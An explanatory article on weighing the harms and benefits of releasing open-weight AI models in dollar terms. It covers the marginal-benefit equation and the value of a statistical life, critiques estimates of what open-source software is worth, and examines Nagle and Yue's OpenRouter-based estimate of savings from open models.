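# Monetized cost-benefit analysis of open-weight AI model releases

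## What a tally of an open release has to measure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it through a website, an app or a paid API. Because nobody can take back a published model, researchers and governments have tried to judge beforehand whether a release will do more good than harm. One method is a monetized cost-benefit analysis, or tally, which estimates the harms and benefits of a release in one unit, usually dollars or expected deaths, and compares them. Most published estimates cover only the harms or only the benefits, and only one comes close to covering both.

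### What publishing the weights changes

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights and large enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places developers' release choices on a scale. It runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, to models they can use only through an app or a programming connection, to models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, to models whose developers also publish the training data and code. People often call every downloadable model "open source", but most developers who publish weights do not publish the data and code.

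*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), described three consequences of publication. One is that outsiders can change the model, mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning lets a small firm adapt a model to a minority language, but it also lets a criminal train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

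The developer also loses control of the copies. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find models, can delist one, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it. A developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. A company that later finds its tally was wrong can do very little about it.

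Finally, people can run the model in private. This benefits a hospital that wants to process patient records without sending them to another company, but it also lets a fraudster work without a provider watching for abuse. Running the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, though, and Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of these models.

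### The basic equation

US agencies have weighed the costs and benefits of major regulations in dollars for decades, and tallies of open models use the same method. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews agencies' analyses, describes the method in a short primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The primer condenses guidance from 2003. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in November 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew the replacement in January 2025, as Robinson recounts.

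Applied to an open release, the method comes down to one line:

**Net benefit = ΔB − (Δp₁ × C₁ + Δp₂ × C₂ + …)**

Δ is the difference between what happens if the developer publishes the weights and what would happen otherwise, which is the comparison case. ΔB is the marginal benefit, the value people get from the open release beyond what they would have had in the comparison case. Each numbered term covers one kind of harmful event. Δp is how much the release raises the probability of that event, usually over a year, and C is the cost of the event if it happens. Multiplying each Δp by its C and adding the results gives the added expected damage.

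For harms that happen constantly, such as fraud, a tally uses the added number of events instead of an added probability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) break down the damage from cyberattacks further by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI. A model can therefore add damage by leading to more attempts, making each likelier to succeed, or making each success worse. Any of these increases is usually called uplift. In their main cyber calculation, they let AI raise the number of attempts and the chance of success but hold the harm per success fixed.

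Expected damage is an average. A one-in-100 yearly chance of losing $500 million has an expected loss of $5 million a year, even though nearly every year would pass with no loss at all. Small frauds totaling $5 million every year have the same expected loss. Many people would not consider the two equally bad, which is one reason the primer tells agencies to show the range of plausible outcomes next to the average.

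### Putting deaths into dollars

Some of the events in a tally kill people, and adding those deaths to property damage requires a dollar value for a death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In an example from the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 has a value of statistical life of $10 million. This is because if 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for that reduction, they spend $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them dies that year.

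Few people buy safety separately, so most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and researchers try to separate that premium from everything else that affects pay. For its 2013 guidance, the department averaged nine such studies, all based on a complete US census of fatal workplace injuries, and arrived at $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It has since adjusted the figure for prices and real incomes. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in effect since March 20, 2026, puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars.

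The $14.2 million value of a statistical life comes from studies of workers who accepted slightly higher risks without knowing which of them would die. It does not measure what any of them would have accepted in exchange for certain death. It therefore cannot settle how much to spend on rescuing a particular trapped miner, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs warns against reading it as the worth of any individual. The figure also holds only for small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death probably could not pay the $1 million that simple proportion implies for avoiding a one-in-ten chance.

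The $14.2 million figure is based on American wages, and under the primer, agencies count effects on US residents and report foreign ones separately. But anyone can download an open model, so it helps and harms people everywhere. An analyst who uses $14.2 million for every death worldwide values foreign deaths at the American figure, a choice the Department of Transportation never had to make. Counting in expected deaths avoids that choice, but then the analyst has to convert the benefits, which are mostly economic, into the same unit.

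### A worked example

Here is an example with invented numbers. If a model that is good at finding software flaws were published openly, it would be worth $130 million a year, after computing costs, to the people who use it to repair their own systems. The tally includes one harm, an attack on a hospital network that causes $580 million in losses and kills 100 people. At $14.2 million each, the deaths add $1.42 billion, for a total of $2 billion.

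Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year without the model and 6% with the weights public. The release adds five percentage points, and 5% of $2 billion is $100 million a year in added expected damage. The net benefit is $130 million minus $100 million, or $30 million a year, so on these numbers the developer should publish.

That answer holds only if the alternative is no model. The developer might instead sell access to anyone, or only to customers it has vetted, and another company might already have published an equally good model. The table gives invented values for each of these cases, and the last column shows the net benefit of the open release compared with each.

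| Comparison case | Value created, $ million a year | Yearly chance of the attack | Net benefit of open release, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1% | +30 |
| Service for vetted customers | 20 | 1.5% | +20 |
| Public paid service | 90 | 3% | −20 |
| Equal open model already available | 125 | 5.9% | +3 |

In every row, the open release creates $130 million of value and leaves a 6% chance of attack. The rows differ only in the alternative to which the release is compared, and that determines whether the net result is positive or negative. Compared with the public service, for example, the release adds $40 million of value but raises the chance of attack by three percentage points, which costs $60 million, for a net loss of $20 million. (The value column excludes subscription fees themselves because they are transfers from users to sellers, which cost-benefit analysts do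 not count as gains or losses.) Two people could agree on everything known about this model and still disagree about publishing it, because one assumes the developer would otherwise shelve it and the other assumes the developer would sell it.

Anterola and colleagues use an exposure multiplier to compare forms of release. They set the AI-enabled harm from a public service at 1, which puts restricted access below 1, while open weights can be above 1. In the example, the public service adds two percentage points to the original 1% probability and the open release adds five, so the multiplier for open weights is 2.5. At a multiplier of 2, the extra damage from opening the model would equal the extra value, $40 million. Open release is therefore better than the public service if the multiplier is below 2, and worse if it is above 2. Anterola and colleagues describe their multipliers as illustrative,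 and they rate the evidence on how much each form of release matters as the weakest in their model.

### Choosing the comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone assessing misuse should identify the existing risk and the existing defenses before attributing anything to open weights. The paper examines seven studies, on dangers from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and finds the risk analysis incomplete in six, meaning that those studies could not by themselves establish an added risk, not that they were wrong. It accepts either the status quo or a restricted release as the comparison, but cautions against assuming that closed models are safe. Users do get around closed models' safeguards, so the public service in the example has a 3% chance of attack rather than 1%.

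Release decisions often involve more than one comparison. When OpenAI considered publishing its gpt-oss model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it in tests with the company's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

Defenders of a release tend to cite the last row of the table, arguing that criminals already have an equal model, so one more does no harm. The argument is sound for harm, but the same reasoning reduces the benefit from $130 million to $5 million, because honest users already have the equal model too. Measuring the harm against existing open models and the benefit against having no model uses two different baselines in one calculation.

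The comparison also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so a model with no open equal today may soon have one. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model in six months, the $30 million in the first row falls to about $16.5 million for the first year, with half the year counted at the full rate and half at the $3 million rate.

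Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can compound over successive releases into a large one. A developer who checks only that the added harm is small has no protection against this. The full equation gives some protection, since each release has to bring more value than the damage it adds. But it fails when two companies each expect the other to publish next month, because both can then record almost no added harm and leave the $100 million a year of expected damage out of their tallies.

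### What official reviews did

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, collected 332 public comments before publishing the report in July 2024. It defined risk as marginal, relative to closed models and other existing technologies, much as the equation does, but did not estimate the equation's terms. NTIA wrote in the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do.

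NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to gather and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew. Waiting has a drawback, because models published in the meantime stay published. NTIA acknowledged part of this problem, noting that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Policymakers in Washington were still disputing the matter in 2026 and had no legal tool for controlling weights, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

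The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper on the economic benefits of open AI and deliberately left the risks for later research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, discuss the benefits and the risks but assign no dollar value to either. For models "not capable enough to be dangerous", they write, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the people deciding will tolerate. The basic equation leaves out risk tolerance, because it counts a small chance of a $2 billion disaster as that chance multiplied by $2 billion. Two governments could therefore accept every number in the hospital example and still choose differently. Tse and colleagues cite the same sentence for the view that the benefits may outweigh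 the risk, but they omit its limit to models that are not dangerous, even though their framework is about models at or near the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

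## Estimating the value of open-source software

People estimating the benefits of open-weight models often borrow a figure from research on open-source software, which economists have studied for much longer. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute, usually for free, such as the Linux operating system and the programming language Python. One research paper contains estimates of its value of $177 million and $8.8 trillion, which differ because the researchers make different assumptions about what companies would do without it.

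### Why free software barely registers

Economists normally measure output by multiplying each good's price by the quantity sold. Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's chief economist, said in an interview with George Washington University's open-source office (*Frank Nagle*, GW OSPO, 2025) that open-source software usually costs nothing and that nobody knows how many copies exist, since anyone can make another for free.

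Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, misses most of what free software does for its users. *From GitHub to GDP*, by Korkmaz, Santiago Calderón and colleagues, describes how US statisticians treat software. They record an investment when an organization buys a packaged program, commissions one or pays its own staff to write one, and they value in-house work by its cost. An engineer's wages for writing open code therefore count, but the statisticians do not separate them from wages for private code. Code that a hobbyist writes at home does not count. If a thousand companies download it, the statisticians still record nothing, because nobody paid. The code raises GDP when those companies use it to make things they sell, but the statistics don't show by how much.

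Economists have tried three ways to estimate the value of open-source software. They add up what the code cost to write, estimate what its users would have to spend to replace it, or look for a statistical link between the amount of open code and GDP.

### The cost of writing the code once

Estimating the cost of writing code requires little more than the code itself. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, recalls an early estimate that reproducing Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion in 2000. Korkmaz and colleagues applied the same idea to 7.6 million projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and estimated that the United States invested $37.8 billion in open-source software in 2019. Total US software investment that year was $527 billion, according to official statistics.

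These figures measure effort, whether or not anyone benefits from it. A program that nobody runs adds as much to the total as an equally long one that much of the web depends on. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to correct this in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. They counted only code that companies demonstrably use.

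Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, describes two sources of data on open-source use. Census II covers code inside the products that tens of thousands of companies build. Its data come from firms that scan their customers' software for outside code to catch license violations and security flaws. BuiltWith's data come from scans of nearly nine million websites and show which open-source packages those sites run. Only 18 packages appear in both sources, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, so combining them involves little double counting.

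Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou then estimated what it would cost to pay programmers to write each package again. They counted its lines of code and converted them into working time with COCOMO II, a formula that software engineers use to predict how long a program will take to write. With its default settings, the formula is approximately:

**Person-months of work = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.10**

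A package of 10,000 lines takes about 37 person-months. One ten times as long takes about 466 person-months, more than ten times the work, because large programs are harder to coordinate. Finally, the researchers multiplied the working time by programmers' pay. They used salaries from the 30 countries with the most GitHub users, according to heise online's *Harvard study*.

On these assumptions, writing all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion. This is far less than the $37.8 billion that Korkmaz and colleagues found for one country in one year, largely because it leaves out the millions of projects that few companies use.

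Under this method, if better programming tools halved the time it takes to write code, the estimated value of all this software would also halve, even though it would be just as useful to the people running it.

### The cost of replacing it everywhere

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the value of open-source software to its users by multiplying the cost of writing each package by the number of companies using it. The total is $8.8 trillion, about 2,120 times the cost of writing all the code once, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

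The range around the $8.8 trillion estimate leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether every company would really rebuild its software. The ends of the range are about 0.3 and 1.5 times the central figure, as are those of the range around $4.15 billion. Changing the assumed wage would produce this pattern, since the wage multiplies everything else in both estimates. Doubt about rebuilding would affect only the $8.8 trillion.

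The total also depends heavily on one programming language, Go, whose packages account for more than $5 trillion of it, according to heise online. They would cost $803 million to write, not much more than the $758 million for JavaScript packages, but their value to users is over four times that of the JavaScript packages.

The paper's best-known claim is that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, traces the arithmetic. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, or roughly 3.5 times the original amount. "3.5 times as much" would be more accurate, because the increase is about 2.6 times 2020 spending. The calculation also adds a one-time rebuilding cost to a yearly budget, although companies would only have to maintain the code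 once they had rebuilt it. To compare the $8.8 trillion with yearly damage from misuse, an analyst would first have to spread it over the life of the code.

The larger problem is the assumption that each company would rebuild everything it uses on its own. Suppose ten firms use a free library of reusable code that would cost $1 million to write. If the library disappeared, the firms could respond in several ways.

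| What happens | Total spending by the ten firms |
|---|---|
| One firm rewrites the library and shares it | $1 million |
| A software company rewrites it and charges each firm $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Each firm rewrites it alone | $10 million |

The $4.15 billion figure corresponds to the first row and the $8.8 trillion figure to the last. But a firm about to spend $1 million on its own version would rather buy one for $150,000, and a seller charging that price needs only seven customers to cover its costs. A firm that gains only $80,000 from the library would neither build nor buy a replacement, so it would lose $80,000.

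A firm therefore loses the lowest of the rebuilding cost, the price of a substitute and the value of having the library at all. The rebuilding cost is an upper bound on this loss and is usually much higher than it. Even the $1.5 million in the second row overstates the loss to society, because $500,000 of it is the seller's profit, which is a transfer.

In an appendix, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou assume instead that one firm recreates the software and charges for it, which gives a value of $177 million, about 50,000 times less than $8.8 trillion. Companies' software spending would then rise by about 0.005%. Whitacre, who ran an open-source funding program at the software company Sentry, argues that the $177 million figure should have been the main estimate. In a forum post, Whitacre gives the example of curl, a data-transfer tool that probably tens of thousands of companies use. If curl were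 not free, Whitacre says, one company would write it and sell it to the rest.

The forum post also quotes the authors' defense that a market-price estimate involves too many complexities and assumptions for the available data. This is reasonable, since lines of code and wages are easy to look up, but nobody can observe the price of a product that has never been sold. The $177 million figure is also hard to believe. If it covers the same code as the $4.15 billion, a seller would earn back only about one twenty-third of the cost of writing it, unless customers paid again every year. However, the lack of price data does not make it more likely that tens of thousands of companies would each write their own curl.

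The authors add that their total is probably too low because their data leave out operating systems, "a substantial omitted category" (quoted in The Stack). Villa makes the same argument about operating systems and web browsers. The coverage is incomplete, but the assumption that everyone rebuilds alone raises the total, probably by much more than the omissions lower it. In the example, the firms spend 85% less if they can buy the library instead.

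The larger figure has still been used more widely. Villa, writing for the open-source company Tidelift, planned to use it "liberally" in responses to the US government. Open edX's *Collaborate on the Core, Compete on the Edges* describes a 2026 keynote in which Nagle repeated it.

### Statistical links to GDP

Researchers can test whether countries' output rises with the amount of open code, which avoids guessing what companies would do. Knut Blind and Torben Schubert worked on two such studies, both using data from 2000 to 2018 for most EU countries and seven others, including the United States and China. They measured open-source activity mainly by commits, the saved changes that developers make to code on GitHub. They estimated how GDP varies with commits after allowing for capital, employment, research spending and patents. The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that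 goes with a 1% change in commits.

*The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, is usually cited for the claim that open source contributes €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's GDP. Its calculation supports a narrower claim, that a 10% increase in open-source activity would go with a GDP gain of roughly that size. The study treats the EU, which then included the United Kingdom, as a single pool of code and finds that GDP has an elasticity of 0.04 with respect to commits. A 10% increase in commits, which the study gives as the growth from 2017 to 2018, would therefore go with 0.4% more GDP, or about €63 billion on the EU's 2018 GDP of €15.9 trillion. Counting contributors instead of commits gives an elasticity of 0.06 and a figure of €95 billion.

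The range of €65 billion to €95 billion is thus the estimated effect of 10% more open-source activity. The study does not estimate the value of all open-source activity. The confusion starts in the study's abstract, which presents the range as the result of about €1 billion that EU companies invested in 2018. The abstract then presents a gain of 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP from 10% more contributions as a further prediction, although this is the same estimate expressed as a percentage. The European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) repeats both claims.

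The study's ratio of benefits to costs also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Dividing €63 billion by the roughly €1 billion cost of the programmers' time gives €63 of benefit per euro. The benefit falls to about €10 per euro when Blind and colleagues account for the contribution of earlier years' code to 2018 output, and to about €4 when they also add the cost of developers' hardware.

Blind and Schubert (2023), in *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software*, separated each country's own commits from those of the rest of the world. A country's GDP rose with the rest of the world's commits (elasticity 0.049) but fell with its own (−0.027). Their explanation is that a country pays for the code its developers write, while every other country can use it for free. Larger countries keep more of the benefit at home, and for the largest, the effect of their own commits is positive.

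Blind and Schubert subtract 0.027 from 0.049 to get 0.022, and conclude that if no country contributed to open source, the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run. For EU countries alone, the figure is 0.8%. The 2.2% estimate gives Estonia the same weight as the United States, so it is not a share of world output. CIRCLE's *Open Source Software-policy can influence the global economy* (2023), from Schubert's research center at Lund University, nevertheless presents it as a contribution of about 2.2% to world GDP.

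The 2.2% figure also depends on applying an elasticity to far too large a change. Elasticities describe small changes, but Blind and Schubert multiply theirs by 100% to estimate the effect of losing all open source. In the equation they fitted, GDP is proportional to commits raised to the power 0.022 if a country's own commits and everyone else's fall together. Cutting commits by half would then lower GDP by 1.5%, cutting them by 99% would lower it by 9.6%, and cutting them to zero would, absurdly, leave no GDP at all. The equation can help estimate the effects of having somewhat more or less open code, but it is of very little use for estimating the effects of having none.

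It is also uncertain how much of the link is causal, since countries with growing technology industries tend to produce both more code and more GDP. Blind and Schubert's result held up in several tests, including one that used differences in education and unemployment to isolate the effect of code. They still warn that factors missing from their model could inflate the estimate, and that commits do not measure whether anyone uses the code. The earlier study's model is another reason for caution, because it implies that a country's own research spending lowers its GDP, a result its authors call puzzling "at first glance".

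In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite both GDP figures as hints of what open-weight models might be worth, but acknowledge that direct studies are scarce. They attribute the €65 billion to €95 billion to "broader open science initiatives", which is not what Blind and colleagues measured.

### What carries over to AI models

Open-weight models are hard to value for the same reasons as open-source software. They have no price, and once people start copying a model, nobody can count its users. The finding that much of the benefit of open-source software goes abroad probably applies to open-weight models too. A government that counts only effects on its own residents could then find a net loss from a release that benefits the world overall.

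The assumption that each company would rebuild what it uses on its own fits AI models even worse than it fits software. A leading model costs far more to train than most libraries cost to write. If 10,000 companies used an open model that cost $50 million to train, the method behind the $8.8 trillion estimate would value the model at $500 billion. Hardly any of those companies could train such a model themselves, and they would not need to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs.

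Open models are easier to value because their paid, closed rivals have market prices, which Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou lacked for open-source software. If an open model does a task as well as a closed one, its value to a company is roughly the price of the closed service minus the cost of running the open model. That running cost matters much more than it does for ordinary software, because a company can usually run a free library on computers it already has, while a large model uses expensive chips for every answer.

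Models also go out of date faster than open-source software. Blind and colleagues cite an analysis of open-source projects in which half the code was still in use after 3.33 years. Linux took more than six years to reach that point. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old. An analyst who treated a model as a lasting asset like Linux would credit it with years of benefits after most users had moved on. Closed rivals also limit how much value an open model can add. Nagle compared open models with the closed ones companies now pay for and told GW OSPO that switching could save the companies about $25 billion.

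## Estimating the value of open AI models

The $25 billion saving that Nagle mentioned comes from a working paper with Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that cost less and scored higher on standard tests. This figure measures savings that users missed by not switching, rather than the value of open models. Open models probably saved their users far less that year.

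### Prices and use on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue took their data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single account. Providers charge for these requests by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a word. Nagle and Yue collected data on each model's daily use and each provider's prices, covering May to September 2025. OpenRouter handled about 1% of world spending on this kind of access.

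Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Much of the price gap comes from competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. A company that hosts an open model also has no training costs to recover.

The difference in quality was much smaller. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on average. An open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

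### Finding a cheaper and better open model

To estimate the missed savings, Nagle and Yue went through the closed models in use each week from June to August 2025. They counted a closed model as dominated if some open model available that week had a higher test score and a lower price. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost $0.18. A customer who sent a billion tokens to GPT-4.1 would have paid $2,000, compared with $180 for Qwen, so the simulation records a saving of $1,820.

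Often several open models beat the same closed one. Nagle and Yue tried three ways of choosing among them: the highest score, the lowest price, and the best ratio of score to price. They also repeated the analysis with three other tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, and people's preferences between two anonymous answers. On average, at least one open model beat each of 92% of closed models, and those closed models handled 79% of the tokens processed by closed models. Moving that use to open models would cut its average price by 70.7% and raise test scores by 14.3%.

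Because the simulation applies one test at a time, a replacement that scores higher on science questions could be worse at programming. A replacement also qualifies if it scores only slightly higher. When Nagle and Yue used people's preferences as the test and chose the cheapest qualifying model, the average score rose by only 0.8%. Few customers would notice such a gain, and a small disadvantage in something the test does not measure could outweigh it.

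### Scaling up to the whole market

Depending on the test and the way of choosing a replacement, the switch saved between 57.4% and 80.0% of spending, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied the median to their estimate of the whole market:

**Missed savings = $35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion**

The market estimate is the less reliable of the two inputs. It starts from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Menlo estimated that spending on access to models had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. Nagle and Yue treated the first figure as spending in all of 2024 and the second as spending in the first half of 2025. They then fitted a curve in which spending grows tenfold every year, and used it to estimate spending of $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025.

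An appendix to their paper shows how much the market estimate depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the same two figures gives a 2025 market of $21.2 billion, and a power law, which bends upward less sharply than the exponential, gives $24.9 billion. Menlo Ventures' later year-end report, *2025* (2025), puts full-year spending on model access at $12.5 billion. The table applies Nagle and Yue's 70.6% to each market size.

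| Basis for the 2025 market | Market, $ billion | Missed savings, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth (Nagle and Yue's choice) | 35.1 | 24.8 |
| Power law | 24.9 | 17.6 |
| Straight line | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Menlo Ventures' year-end figure | 12.5 | 8.8 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Menlo's year-end figure excludes models that customers run through cloud companies such as Amazon. Still, if companies spent $8.4 billion in the first half of the year, a total of $12.5 billion would mean that spending halved in the second half, while the market was booming. Either the narrower definition excluded a lot of spending, or the $8.4 billion was closer to a yearly rate than to six months' spending. Menlo's press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), describes it as spending in the first six months, so Nagle and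 Yue had good reason to read it that way.

Nagle and Yue made two other estimates of the market's size, $42.7 billion from Google's token counts and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's revenue. For both, they assumed that OpenRouter's share of one company's business matches its share of the whole market. They describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, which seems right. The missed savings could plausibly have been from under $10 billion to over $40 billion.

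### Why users did not switch

None of these figures subtracts the cost of switching. Nagle acknowledged this when interviewed for Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, saying that switching may be cheaper in the long run but costly in the short run. Companies write their instructions and software around how a particular model behaves. If a company could save $50,000 a year with an open model but would need $80,000 of engineering work to adopt it, the simulation records a $50,000 saving, although the company would lose $30,000 in the first year.

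Some users may also be misinformed. Nagle and Yue have met organizations that believe using an open model will expose their data to competitors. Others fear that foreign agents could intercept what they send to a foreign-trained model, even if it runs on their own computers. Other users may have good reasons to pay more for closed models. Standard tests can miss reliability and safety, and customers can hold a large provider responsible when things go wrong. Many of the best open models also come from Chinese companies that some customers do not trust. One respondent to Menlo's mid-2025 survey started with Llama and DeepSeek but dropped them because they could not keep up with closed models.

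Nagle and Yue acknowledge that the data cannot show which explanation matters more. Better information could recover much of the $24.8 billion if most users are misinformed. But if most know what they are buying, the $24.8 billion measures how much they value what closed models offer beyond price and test scores, and is evidence that open models are worth less to them than the tests suggest.

Even if switching to open models cost nothing, society would gain less than the $24.8 billion users would save. According to Nagle and Yue, closed models cost more largely because their sellers face less competition, so much of the savings would come out of sellers' revenue. In a cost-benefit analysis, that part is a transfer, and only the computing power and other resources freed by the switch are a gain to society.

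The estimate also compares two worlds with the same open models. It therefore cannot be used as ΔB, the marginal benefit in the basic equation, which depends on what would happen if a developer did not publish a model.

### What users would lose without open models

Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have spent if those models had not existed and the users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion based on their market figure of $35.1 billion. With Menlo's year-end market figure, the range would be about $125 million to $440 million.

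This is much closer to the marginal benefit of open models than the $24.8 billion is. It is small partly because relatively few people on OpenRouter used open models in 2025, and partly because many of those who did could have moved to inexpensive closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. It covers only paid use through hosts, however, and leaves out people who run models on their own computers, as well as models that someone has fine-tuned. A fuller estimate of the loss to users would have three parts:

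**Loss = extra cost for those who switch + value lost by those who stop + higher prices for those who already use closed models**

Nagle and Yue estimate the first part but assume that everyone switches. Suppose an open model costs $0.23 per million tokens and the cheapest adequate closed model costs $1.00. A user who values the work at $2.00 would switch and lose $0.77, while a user who values it at $0.60 would stop and lose $0.37. Counting a $0.77 loss for both users overstates the total. The $8.8 trillion estimate overstates the loss in the same way, because it assumes that every company would rebuild the free software it uses.

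The third part, the effect of open models on closed-model prices, could be larger than the other two combined. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), which Nagle wrote for the Linux Foundation, says that competition from open models keeps prices in check. Nagle and Yue think this is likely but do not estimate the effect. If closed models cost 10% more without open rivals, their users would pay about $3.4 billion more in a $35.1 billion market, nearly three times the top of the $350 million to $1.23 billion range. Most of that would be a transfer to the sellers, although some users would also give up uses that were no longer worth the price.

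Researchers could measure the effect by comparing price changes for closed models that gain an open rival of similar quality with price changes for those that don't. Separating the causes would be difficult because closed developers also compete with each other and computing costs keep falling. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly moved during the summer of 2025. Any pressure from open rivals must therefore have acted mainly on the prices developers chose for new models.

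These estimates all concern open models as a group. A single release usually adds much less, because its users could move to another open model instead of a closed one. The benefit that open models already deliver is much larger when compared with having no AI model at all. To estimate that benefit, researchers would need to find the most that users would pay for the work, either by asking them or by observing how much usage falls when a model's price rises.

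### The shift toward open models in 2026

Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. The company attributes much of the change to agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one task. Agents produced 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% the following November. During 2026, open models became good enough to run them.

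Chinese developers account for most of the growth. In the week ending November 22, Chinese models held six of the top nine places on OpenRouter and handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens (53%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That was about 85% of the top nine's combined total.

Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money but handle only about a quarter of the tokens, so they must cost at least seven times as much per token as open models. The price gap that Nagle and Yue found has therefore not closed, but the 70.6% saving no longer applies because customers have already moved much of their use to open models. The speed of this change suggests that many users in 2025 were waiting for better open models rather than overlooking good ones.

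Valuing all this new use at closed models' prices would overstate the savings. In the last full week of November 2026, open models on OpenRouter handled about 195 trillion tokens. At the 2025 price gap of $1.63 per million tokens, that would be a saving of about $318 million in one week, far more than the $182 million in revenue that Nagle and Yue projected for the platform in all of 2025. Users buy most of these tokens only because they are cheap. OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, while spending grew 8.4-fold.

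### Why OpenRouter is not the whole market

OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that pass through it. According to Yicai Global, this leaves out requests sent directly to a developer such as OpenAI, use through cloud companies, models that organizations run on their own computers, and consumer apps. People choose OpenRouter because it makes switching between models easy, so Nagle expects them to be more willing than most to try open models.

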